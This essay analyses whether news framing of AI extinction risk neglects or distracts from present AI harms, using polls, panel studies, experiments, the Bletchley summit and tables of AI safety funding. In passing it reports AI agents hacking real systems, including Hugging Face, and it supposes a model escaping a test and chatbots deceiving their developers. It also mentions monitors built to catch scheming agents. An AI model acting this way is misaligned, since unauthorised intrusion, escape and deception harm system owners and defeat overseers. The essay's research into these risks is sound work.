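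YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 percent to 44 percent.

### Why a rise after a news wave proves little

Even if the YouGov figure for liberals had jumped in a single month, just after the evening news led with the risk of extinction from AI, it would be hard to attribute the jump to the coverage, because other things changed too.

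One such event was the companies' disclosure that their models had broken into real computer systems. Most people could learn of this only from the news, so in one sense coverage must have mattered. But the neglect argument holds only if the *framing* mattered too, so that people who read about the same break-ins in a different frame would have ended up with different fears. Polls can't settle this, because a rise in concern caused by an accurately reported event looks the same as one caused by the framing.

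People also had more direct experience of AI. According to Pew, 33 percent of American adults had ever used a chatbot as of August 2024, and 49 percent were using one by February 2026. Use probably grew more than these figures suggest, since the earlier question also counted people who had tried a chatbot once and given up. Use could move opinion either way, because a person who relies on a chatbot at work may become less afraid of it or begin to worry about losing their job. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that 48 percent of daily users were worried about AI.

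Party politics also appears to affect confidence in AI. In the Rutgers survey, 56 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest in late 2024. By August 2026, the figures were 44 percent for Democrats and 56 percent for Republicans. Confidence among the whole public hardly changed, standing at 46 percent, so the overall figure doesn't reflect these large, opposite shifts. The most obvious explanation is that Donald Trump returned to office and made AI development a priority, and that partisans changed their views in response.

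Differences in news coverage may partly explain this split between liberals and conservatives. By September 2026, Fox News was mocking fears of extinction while ABC and NBC led with them. But people's politics also seems to affect how they respond to the same argument. When Engagious (2026), a firm that tests political messages, told respondents that they should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were warning about them, liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

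The partisan gap also seems to be wider when pollsters ask for a stronger view. In Politico's poll, 70 percent of Kamala Harris voters and 60 percent of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called AI's risks "very serious" in an Economist/YouGov poll on 18–21 September. The two polls divided people differently and asked about different risks, so the comparison is rough. Still, the parties plausibly differ less on whether there is a risk than on how much it matters.

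A better test would follow the same people over time and compare those who saw more of the coverage with those who saw less. Suppose concern rises from 50 to 65 percent among heavy news readers and from 45 to 55 percent among people who avoid the news. Because concern rose by 10 points even among people who avoided the news, direct exposure to coverage might explain only 5 points of the readers' 15-point increase. This comparison is still imperfect, since people who avoid the news can hear about the coverage from friends who follow it.

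### A Dutch panel and its newspapers

In *The next media-fueled moral technology panic* (2025), a study of ChatGPT, Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam collected 2,056 articles that Dutch newspapers and news sites published between January and October 2023. They also surveyed the same group of Dutch adults repeatedly over those months. Their analysis began with 1,212 people and ended with 750.

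At the start, respondents said how many days a week they used each news outlet. For each survey wave, the researchers counted the articles about ChatGPT that every outlet had published in the previous four weeks, and gave each person an exposure score:

exposure = ln(sum over outlets of days used per week × number of articles)

Someone who read a paper with 20 articles five days a week and a paper with 10 articles two days a week would have a total of 120 (5 × 20 + 2 × 10). The logarithm of that total gives a score of about 4.8, slightly above the panel average. Using the logarithm stops a few people who read everything from dominating the results. To measure tone, the researchers used a language model to classify each sentence about ChatGPT as negative, neutral or positive, then estimated how much of each kind a person had probably seen.

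Exposure did help people find out that ChatGPT existed. Among respondents who had not heard of it in one survey wave, the model predicted that 45 percent of those with low exposure (one standard deviation below average) would learn of it by the next, compared with 54 percent of those with high exposure (one standard deviation above). The researchers controlled for age, education, social media use and attitudes to technology.

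The tone of the coverage had no detectable effect on whether people thought ChatGPT would make society better or worse. The estimated effect of positive news was 0.04 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.03, so the plausible range is about −0.02 to 0.10. Even the top of that range is only about a seventh of a point on the 1-to-7 scale people used to answer. The estimates for negative and neutral news were even closer to zero.

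People can hear of ChatGPT without thinking it important, so this result does not prove agenda setting. The exposure scores are also crude. They assume that people see a news site's ChatGPT articles in proportion to the number of days a week they open the site, and errors of that kind tend to hide real effects. The panel was not a random sample of the Dutch population.

The study's most serious limit is that it took place in a year when coverage was calm. Dubèl and colleagues set out to study a panic, but the share of negative sentences in the Dutch coverage fell during 2023, and respondents grew slightly more positive. The study therefore can't show how the public would react to three American networks leading with extinction. It also measured tone towards ChatGPT, so an article that dismissed loss of control as science fiction and one that took it seriously could get the same score.

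Random assignment would address several of these problems. Neuroscience News described three experiments in which a Zurich team randomly assigned headlines about catastrophic or present risks to more than 10,000 people.

### Do warnings of extinction move people to act?

The neglect argument assumes that better coverage of loss of control would increase public pressure to address it. Some people who take that risk seriously disagree. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead. They wrote the paper for the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and the agency Blue State, and it is openly a campaign strategy. They want the public to demand regulation, and they expect concern about everyday harms to produce rules that also reduce catastrophic harms.

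The paper gives three psychological reasons why talk of extinction fails. People avoid reminders of death and defend themselves against the message. They underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast of AI rapidly improving itself feels unrealistic. They also engage more easily with things that relate to their own lives, and being outcompeted by a superintelligence seems remote from them. These are general findings about human psychology that the paper applies to AI by analogy.

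The direct evidence is a test of 18 messages, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall but came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This method, called maximum difference scaling, is good at separating messages that people would otherwise all rate highly, but it does not measure whether any of them works. Every question produces one "most" and one "least", so a message can gain only when another loses. Some theme would have come last even if all 18 messages had been very moving. Each theme also had only three messages, so the wording of one could noticeably change the theme's score. One line about AI as a therapist lowered the score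 for the mental health theme, which was about zero without it.

The test also did not track whether anyone signed a petition or called a legislator. In the paper's focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. People may therefore find the winning theme compelling without acting on it.

Trippenbach and colleagues also argue that three years of prominent warnings had failed to mobilise the public. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low, and those for "AI regulation" were near zero until news of suicides linked to chatbots in August 2025. This is some evidence that people ignored the warnings, but they may seldom have heard them, because extinction was a minor subject in news about AI's harms for most of that time.

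September 2026 was a harder test because nearly everyone heard the warnings. The polls suggest that people don't ignore talk of human extinction. In Quinnipiac's poll, 73 percent said they were concerned. In Politico's, about half thought that AI leaders who give such warnings believe them, while 26 percent suspected marketing. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, after a talk and discussion at Harvard, the audience's median estimate of the risk from advanced AI, if its development went unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 percent, and that the people who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most. People who attend such an event are hardly typical, though, and this audience's estimate was already high before the talk.

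Yet the paper acknowledged that people are concerned. It cited polls taken before the wave, in which around 60 percent already worried about loss of control. It claimed that this concern doesn't turn into action, and a poll about concern can't refute that.

Other results from 2026 support its practical advice. Fear for jobs was growing independently of warnings about extinction. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reported for Gallup that 27 percent of workers worried that technology would make their job obsolete, up seven points in a year. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* also found worry about job losses rising in June. Engagious found that people backed six AI policies, including a "kill switch" for AI, whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

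None of this had made AI a leading national issue by autumn 2026. The survey behind the Seismic paper questioned about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025, and AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. On 29 October 2026, seven weeks after Coxon's post and days before the American midterm elections, Saad (2026) reported in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war were voters' top priorities.

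Trippenbach and colleagues cite research showing that elites and institutions mostly decide policy on issues the public does not rank highly. If that holds for AI, a headline could affect budgets without changing voters' priorities, provided that a minister or foundation officer with influence over those budgets read it.

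## Does attention to one AI risk come at the expense of another?

The neglect argument and the distraction argument share a third premise, that attention to one AI risk comes at the expense of another, but they disagree about which risk loses attention. Most of the evidence concerns the distraction argument, because that was the complaint people were making in 2023.

### From finite attention to lost priorities

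Most of the people who complained gave no account of how the loss would happen. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, did give one. Three of the four worked at universities in Montreal and the fourth at Google. Their essay appeared in the magazine Noema in July 2023, soon after the May 2023 statement on extinction. It argues roughly as follows:

1. Governments can pass only so many laws in a year, academics can study only so many risks, and funders have only so much money.
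2. Attention is limited too, and people take cues from each other about where to direct it, so it collects on a few subjects.
3. Making extinction a global priority means ranking it among society's highest concerns, so attention and resources must come from something else.
4. They will come from current AI concerns such as privacy, biased decisions and the effect on workers.
5. The harm runs one way. Putting existential risk first may weaken work on known harms, but "the converse is not true."

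The first three steps are hard to dispute, but the fourth doesn't follow from them. A subject outside AI could lose attention instead, as in the public arenas model. The essay itself lists climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and migration as subjects that might.

The argument that attention to existential risk from AI distracts from AI's present harms depends on total attention to AI being nearly fixed. Suppose the public has 100 units of attention, with 1 going to existential risk from AI, 3 to AI's present harms and 96 to everything else. Existential risk then rises to 3. If the two extra units come from all other subjects in proportion to their size, present harms fall from 3 to 2.94, a negligible drop. If AI as a whole can never have more than 4 units, present harms fall from 3 to 1. Limited hours and budgets do not impose such a limit on AI, and public attention to AI has grown enormously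 since ChatGPT appeared.

If total attention is fixed, more for either risk means less for the other, so the fifth step needs a separate reason. Richards and colleagues argued that work on present harms also protects against remote ones. For example, teaching people to resist AI scams should also help against a manipulative superintelligence. But they accepted that some research on existential risk also brings immediate benefits, such as better ways to detect manipulative behaviour in AI systems, so the benefits run both ways. If the fifth step is right, attention to misinformation takes none away from loss of control, which would also defeat the neglect argument.

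### Issues that compete and issues that rise together

Communication researchers have tested whether attention to one issue comes at the expense of another on subjects other than AI. *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction* (Zhu, 1992) described agenda setting as a zero-sum game, in which one issue can gain only what another loses. An American network newscast had about 22 minutes for 12 to 15 stories. Poll respondents could think of four or five important problems at most, even when they were allowed to name as many as they liked.

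Zhu tested the theory on the federal budget deficit, the Gulf War and the recession, using 48 weeks of news and 16 opinion polls from 1990 and 1991. News about the deficit and news about the war each drew public concern away from the other issue. But news about either one increased concern about the recession, which Zhu attributed to reporters' repeated speculation about how the deficit and the war would affect the economy. Zhu still called competition the norm because four of the six relationships went in the predicted direction, though two of those four were not statistically significant. Thirty years later, Peng and Zhu's *Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence* (2022) described the question of whether public issues mainly compete or cooperate as unsettled.

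A reporter can easily move from a story about a chatbot that deceives customers to one about a chatbot that deceives its developers, so AI risks seem more like the war and the recession than the war and the deficit. Environmental news is a closer parallel. On Swedish public television between 1961 and 2010, when one environmental problem got heavy coverage, the others got more coverage too.

Explanations of a single event may draw more attention away from each other than separate topics do. After the Sewol ferry disaster in South Korea in 2014, the government and the ferry's owner were rival targets for blame, and over four months attention to one displaced attention to the other. A report about a model that escapes from a test can likewise focus on the model's behaviour or on the engineers who switched off its safeguards. Such a report could increase attention to AI risk as a whole while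 reducing attention to one explanation of the escape.

A new risk may also draw attention away from an older one without reducing worry about it. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, used the arrival of Covid-19 as a natural experiment in the United States, Italy and China. As attention to the pandemic and worry about it rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. A panel of 1,858 people in Britain, surveyed in April 2019 and June 2020, also showed little decline in concern about climate change.

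### Doomsday headlines and everyday harms

The Zurich experiments are the most direct test for AI. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, recruited 10,800 people online: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice. One group read five headlines, with their opening text, about AI's existential risks. Other groups read five about its immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing style would be the same across topics.

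Participants then rated various outcomes. In the first study, they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome. In the second, they rated how likely each was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. In the third, they gave all three ratings.

The doomsday headlines did raise ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. The rise on a ten-point scale in June was 0.31, but not significant after a correction for the number of tests. The correction matters because the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four would pass the usual significance threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

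If the distraction argument is right, the same headlines should lower ratings of immediate harms. In this table, the adjusted P value is the probability, after the correction, of seeing a change at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change after doomsday headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
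| Capability | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes are increases, though only one is clearly significant. The strongest evidence for the distraction argument is the 0.42-point fall in perceived impact in May, which was just short of significance at the usual 0.05 threshold. Such a fall is plausible, because someone who has just read about human extinction might find a biased hiring program less important by comparison. But the June study was larger and found no fall. Its unadjusted P value of 0.45 implies a range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points, so a drop as large as May's looks unlikely.

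The article's title makes a stronger claim than these numbers support. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that talking about distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to current ones.

Five headlines are also far fewer than people see in months of news. And rating how serious a harm would be is closer to measuring worry than attention, which Sisco and colleagues found can fall while worry holds steady. A participant could keep rating biased lending as a serious harm without ever reading about it again. The bioethicist Nancy Jecker, who made the distraction argument with colleagues in 2024, said in the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* that she worried most about "what's not being said and where the spotlight isn't". Researchers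 could test that claim by counting news stories, but not by surveying people about their fears.

The ratings also don't show what people would do with their money or votes. Some participants had the chance to sign a petition for responsible AI development, and others answered questions about AI policy, but Hoes and Gilardi based their conclusion about distraction on the three ratings.

The experiments provide even less support for the neglect argument. One group read only about immediate risks, so the same design could show whether such headlines reduce concern about extinction, but the article gives no estimate of that effect.

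Arvind Narayanan, who studied the election deepfakes with Kapoor, wrote when the article came out that he had been wrong about the distraction argument and had changed his mind more than a year before. He distinguished individuals' opinions from the coalitions that try to influence policy, and thought neither had suffered. His reason was that campaigners for AI ethics and AI safety had often benefited from each other's efforts, even though they were unwilling to work together. This is one observer's judgement, but it contradicts a position he had held in public.

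### Searches, followers and grants

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) broke the distraction argument into premises and found most of them unsupported. One premise is that talk of extinction increases investment in AI. Investment in generative AI did grow almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they thought ChatGPT was a simpler explanation. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.

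Swoboda and colleagues claimed that attention to existential risk can increase attention to other risks. As support, they relied on a late 2023 analysis by Erich Grunewald, who worked in AI governance and described himself as closer to the existential-risk camp. Grunewald had noticed that people on both sides asserted their view without checking whether it was true. He looked at new policies, Google searches, the Twitter followers of AI ethics advocates, grants, and the history of environmentalism. His data end a few months after interest in extinction surged in spring 2023, so they cover only the first effects.

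For the searches, he used a simple model:

interest in a topic = b × interest in existential risk + c × interest in AI + everything else

Grunewald measured each quantity in standard deviations, so b is the number of standard deviations by which searches for a topic change when searches for existential risk rise by one. It was +0.3 for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI, and −0.3 for copyright. For algorithmic bias it was +0.2, with a range that just included zero. He considered copyright the only topic that might have lost attention to existential risk, although his estimate for "AI ethics" was also slightly negative, at −0.1, with a range that excluded zero. Searches for copyright were still higher after the spring than in the months before it.

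These figures measure cause and effect only if "everything else" is unrelated to interest in existential risk, which is unlikely. A televised hearing about both extinction and bias would lead viewers to search for both, and the model would count that as an effect of one search on the other. Grunewald admitted that the model was not accurate.

The follower counts are even weaker evidence. Meredith Whittaker, Emily Bender and Narayanan all saw their follower counts rise sharply around or after that spring, but a critic can become well known by arguing about extinction without readers learning much about biased lending.

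The grants are more relevant to the distraction argument. Grunewald listed what the Ford and MacArthur foundations had given to the Algorithmic Justice League, the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) and AI for the People, which all work on present harms.

| Funder and recipient | Grant in 2021 | Grant in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Ford to Algorithmic Justice League | $0.57m over 5 years | $1.33m over 3 years (August) |
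| Ford to DAIR | $1.00m over 3 years | $1.10m over 2 years (August) |
| Ford to AI for the People | $0.30m | none listed |
| MacArthur to Algorithmic Justice League | none listed | $0.50m over 2 years |
| MacArthur to DAIR | $1.00m over 2 years | none listed |
| MacArthur to AI for the People | $0.20m over 2 years | $0.35m over 2 years |

Averaged over their terms, Ford's grants to the Algorithmic Justice League rose from about $114,000 a year to $443,000, and its grants to DAIR rose from about $333,000 to $550,000. Only the Ford grants are dated by month, so MacArthur's 2023 grants may have come before the spring. Foundations also take months to decide on grants, as Grunewald acknowledged, and nobody knows what these groups would have received without the extinction warnings. Still, the list makes a sudden collapse in funding implausible, and Grunewald claimed little more than that.

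Grunewald also doubted a common reply to the distraction argument, that environmentalists don't complain that climate change distracts from habitat loss. He thought this was because hardly any environmentalists care only about near-term problems. Air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, and he thought climate change might have drawn attention away from it.

He eventually came to think the whole dispute was unimportant. He argued that people disagree about distraction because they disagree about how large the risks are. Someone who is sure that AI cannot cause extinction will consider any attention to the idea a waste, even if it takes nothing away from other problems. He is probably right about why the dispute persists, but a funder who takes both kinds of risk seriously still needs to know whether promoting one will harm work on the other.

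### Four roundtables at Bletchley Park

Crowding out should be easiest to find where capacity is fixed. Britain's AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, had places for about 100 participants and four roundtables on risks. The programme in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists their topics as the misuse of advanced AI in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, unpredictable leaps in capability, loss of control, and the integration of AI into society. Election disruption, bias, crime, online safety and global inequality all had to share the roundtable on society.

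Three of the four roundtables therefore dealt at least partly with catastrophic risks. Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit* reported that trade unions and civil society organisations had widely criticised the event as a "missed opportunity", partly because of this emphasis.

The UK government had explained the choice before the summit. It argued that the OECD, the Council of Europe and other international bodies were already working on AI's wider harms, and that individual countries could address misinformation, bias and automation at home. It said the summit should complement that work rather than duplicate it.

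This reason holds if the other bodies could address present harms, which would then lose little from having a smaller place at Bletchley. But a place on their agendas isn't equivalent to one at Bletchley, where the prime minister personally convened governments and companies on the second day. Few OECD working groups get that kind of attention. The UK government also said it had welcomed discussion of AI's broadest possible impacts before the summit, but a preparatory workshop is a poor substitute for a roundtable at the event.

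Grunewald counted the Bletchley summit as some evidence of crowding out. He thought President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was stronger evidence against it, since the order covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses while existential risk was getting unusual attention. He also compared Bletchley with environmental summits, which discuss climate change more than litter because climate change is a global problem. Swoboda and colleagues later made a similar comparison. The distinction between global and local problems was only part of the British government's reasoning, since the government left misinformation and bias partly to other international bodies and so can't have regarded them as purely local.

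A fair test would also have to account for what would have happened without the concern about catastrophe. Britain called the summit to discuss the dangers of the most advanced AI. Without that concern, there might have been no summit, and so no roundtable on bias and elections. In that case, the concern about catastrophe led to one more discussion of present harms and took no attention away from them.

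The discussions were less one-sided than the programme. According to the chairs' summaries in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023*, the group on loss of control concluded that current models posed no existential risk, but that there wasn't enough evidence to rule it out for future models. The group on society used the other camp's term for its own subject, describing AI's known risks as "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". The UK government's closing statement still named misuse, loss of control and leaps in capability as particularly pressing.

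Legislative time and expert staff are limited in much the same way, at least for a year or two. A committee that devotes all ten of its AI hearings to extinction has none left for hiring software. If a government has 20 people who can test advanced models, the weeks they spend on biological weapons leave fewer for bias, and training more people takes time. But one hearing or law can cover several risks, as the executive order did, so a limit on hearings or laws doesn't always limit the number of risks addressed.

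Some conflicts between AI safety goals would remain even if time and staff were unlimited. Participants at Bletchley warned that nobody can withdraw a dangerous model after its developer has released it openly, so limits on open release might reduce the risk of losing control. Richards and colleagues objected that the same limits could hinder rules that promote transparency or prevent monopolies. Swoboda and colleagues conceded a smaller conflict, because removing bias from training data might help with present harms but do nothing about extinction.

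### The direction nobody has tested

Attention to one AI risk most plausibly comes at the expense of another on agendas that have a deadline and room for only a few items, and least plausibly in what individuals worry about. Budgets fall in between, because a foundation's money is limited in any one year, but over several years a frightening subject can bring in donors who would never have paid for work on biased software.

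None of this research measures whether attention to misinformation and other present harms reduces attention to loss of control, which is the effect that matters for the neglect argument. Researchers could begin by showing people headlines about deepfakes and then giving them a few pounds to divide between a charity that works on misinformation and one that works on loss of control. Participants would also need the option of keeping the money. Otherwise, every extra pound for one charity would mean a pound less for the other, and the design itself would produce the crowding out.

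Trippenbach and colleagues plan to talk about jobs and children instead of extinction. This carries little risk if attention to present harms increases attention to loss of control or leaves it unchanged. But if it reduces that attention, a successful campaign could leave loss of control more neglected than before.

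## Philanthropic money and what it follows

Private donors are a good first test of the fourth premise, that money follows public attention, because a foundation can change its priorities without persuading voters or passing a law. But donors also have their own beliefs, and those who fund work on AI risk started with two very different sets.

One group of funders believes advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe. The largest by far is Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025), which mainly spends the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grants for Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped build Skype. Longview Philanthropy mostly advises other wealthy donors on where to give.

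The other group includes the Ford Foundation, the MacArthur Foundation and the Omidyar Network. They came to AI through their concern with civil rights, democracy and the power of technology companies, and mostly fund work on present harms. On 1 November 2023, the opening day of the Bletchley Park summit, US Vice President Kamala Harris announced that ten foundations, including these three, had committed more than $200 million to AI work in the public interest. In October 2025 ten foundations, several of which had joined the 2023 commitment, formed a coalition called Humanity AI and pledged $500 million over five years.

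Both figures are pledged amounts, and foundations can count grants they would have made anyway towards a pledge. Spread evenly, the Humanity AI pledge comes to $100 million a year. That is a lot compared with the grants of around $1 million or less that Ford and MacArthur were making to groups such as the Algorithmic Justice League up to 2023.

Some donors belong partly to both groups. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a research fund of over $10 million whose backers include four AI companies, Tallinn and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. Packard joined both the 2023 pledge and Humanity AI. The fund invited proposals on synthetic content as well as biosecurity, and one of its grants pays Apollo Research to build monitors that catch AI agents scheming. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records $450,000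 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, meetings of leading scientists on reducing AI's risks. Packard filed the 2026 part under "Just Societies, Democracy, Rights, and Governance". It also published *AI and Democracy*, a 2026 report by Shevin, Born and Kirby. Two of the three work for Packard, and one used to work for Ford.

### Thirteen funders in one table

Manifund, a website where donors fund projects in public, keeps a running list of AI safety funders called the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). The 1 November version covers 13 funders, including Manifund itself, but leaves out the foundations that work on present harms. The last column here describes the basis of each 2026 figure.

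| Funder | 2025, $m | Expected 2026, $m | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Its own forecast of commitments |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | A target on a page that Longview has taken down |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | An upper limit, covering all its focus areas |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 | A plan, with over 60 raised by August |
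| SFF | 35 | 64 | Recommendations it has announced |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Its own forecast for one round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | Private communications |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Manifund's estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | Grants to date, extended to a full year |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | 10 | A year's share of a multi-year pledge |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | Grants to date, extended to a full year |
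| Transformative AI Fund | 1.2 | 4 | Mostly money left by the fund it replaced |
| **Total** | **566** | **1,852** | |

The 2025 figures total about $0.57 billion, with 72 percent from Coefficient Giving. The expected 2026 figures total about $1.85 billion, more than three times as much, with 54 percent from Coefficient.

Some of this money appears twice. BlueDot gives small grants out of funds that came partly from Coefficient, and the Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund. The Long-Term Future Fund, since replaced by the Transformative AI Fund, put about $2 million into Lightcone Commons. If all of BlueDot's grants and the known transfers in the other two cases were duplicates, removing them would lower the 2026 total by about $16 million, or less than 1 percent, so Manifund is right that the overlaps hardly affect the total.

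Counting each fund as a separate donor can overstate how many independent donors there are. Moskovitz personally funded $29 million of SFF's main 2026 round and pledged about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons. These are separate sums, but they come from the same donor.

The table leaves out more than it counts twice. It has no 2025 figure for Astralis, although Astralis raised and spent more than $30 million in its first 18 months. It also omits the Future of Life Institute's $7 million of grants in 2025 and the chip maker NVIDIA's promise of computing time worth $250 million over five years. Manifund's separate database, Trace, covers more than 800 funders and $3.5 billion of grants since 2007. The table's expected funding for 2026 alone equals more than half of that sum.

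Even the figure for Coefficient in 2025 is uncertain. Manifund added $324 million from a fund for AI to $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks more generally. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its 2025 commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field) at $351 million. Coefficient's share of the year's money would be 69 percent using that figure alone, or 74 percent with the $85 million added.

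The 2026 column combines grants already made with grants that are only hoped for. Coefficient's public database listed $287 million for the year by mid-October. It omitted at least three grants, of $160 million, more than $70 million and $10 million, which bring the total that outsiders can trace to about $527 million, roughly half of the forecast. Some of these grants run for several years, so a grantee may receive some of the 2026 money in 2028. If Longview only matched its 2025 giving and the OpenAI Foundation gave only the $130 million in grants that it was finalising in June, the column's total would be about $1.59 billion.

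That would still be nearly three times the 2025 figure, so there is certainly a large rise to explain.

### Entering a field that others mocked

Open Philanthropy entered the field in 2015, when good press was hard to get. It added about $1.2 million to Elon Musk's $10 million for the Future of Life Institute's first research grants, which the institute's *Grant programs* lists as 34 projects. Musk and Stephen Hawking received a Luddite award around the same time.

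In May 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, explained why he wanted to make AI risk a major priority. He judged causes by their importance, how much useful work a donor could fund, and how few others were funding it. He thought there was at least a 10 percent chance that within 20 years AI would change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution had. He also counted it as a reason to give that very few philanthropists were working on the dangers.

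For a funder with that rule, the effect described in the fourth premise can be reversed. If mocking coverage persuades other donors to stay away from AI safety, the field becomes more neglected, and Open Philanthropy has more reason to fund it. Public opinion can still affect such a funder, since ridicule might also discourage good researchers and leave less worth funding. The institute's 2015 open letter probably helped counter that discouragement, because it showed that established AI researchers took the subject seriously.

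Alexander Berger, now Coefficient Giving's chief executive, came to Open Philanthropy to research global public health and was initially "a bit skeptical" of the interest in AI, according to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*.

The neglect argument is stronger for donors who never entered the field. A rich person who read in 2016 or 2023 that loss of control was science fiction may have given to a hospital instead, and no list of AI safety grants would show it. We would expect one funder to dominate if many others had stayed away for that reason, but also if they had never heard of the field, had no staff who could judge it, or preferred hospitals. Someone could test this by interviewing wealthy donors who considered AI safety and declined, though people are not always reliable about why they did not do something.

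In the table, funders that existed before ChatGPT (Coefficient, Longview, Macroscopic, SFF and the fund that became the Transformative AI Fund) supplied 95 percent of the 2025 total and account for 74 percent of the money expected in 2026. This is rough evidence that three years of intense public interest in AI had brought in very little money from new funders by 2025, however AI risk was framed. New funders' share grows in 2026 largely because of the OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth comes from OpenAI.

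### From $168 million to a billion

Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and in September 2026 it expected to commit more than $1 billion that year. In a post, the head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking gave two main reasons for the urgency. The first was that many experts had come to expect transformative AI sooner. The grantmaking head had too, because of rapid progress in AI's abilities, the rise of AI agents that write software, the revenue of the leading companies and daily use of the tools. The second was that Coefficient expected a wave of new donors and wanted to build organisations able to use their money well.

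The post does not cite newspapers or polls as a reason. The omission is weak evidence that they had no influence, since a funder is unlikely to admit reacting to headlines. But the dates support that conclusion. The first doubling came in 2025, and Coefficient committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, the month before AI risk led the American evening news.

Coefficient's grants to other causes are also evidence against a simple media effect. Its biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million by September 2026, a fivefold increase that nearly matches the one for AI. Biosecurity is an imperfect comparison, because people worry that AI will help someone design a pathogen, so global health is a better one. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses a gift to the charity evaluator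 GiveWell announced on 23 July 2026, which no burst of alarming news about malaria can explain. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that its giving to all causes passed $1 billion in 2025, up by more than half in a year. Part of the increase for AI therefore comes from a larger total budget, although AI funding grew faster than the total.

Real events appear to have influenced some donors. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) explains over $1 million of grants by saying that the risks are "no longer hypothetical", and points to an Anthropic model that could break into computer networks without help. That reason concedes something to the critics, because it implies that a hypothetical danger had a weaker claim on the money. But Founders Pledge was writing for potential donors and may have chosen the argument it thought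 would persuade them. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, helped investigate, and Coefficient later cited that work when it described its grant of more than $70 million to Redwood. Coefficient had helped Redwood get started years earlier, though, so the hack at most led it to give more to a group it already supported.

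Share prices may affect philanthropic funding more than public framing does. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, published on 4 September, Stan (2026) estimated the next wave of philanthropic money at $40 billion a year and linked it to two stock-market listings. Founders and employees of AI companies hold shares that they can donate only once there are buyers. An AI boom could therefore increase both news coverage and donations, even if the coverage didn't influence any donors.

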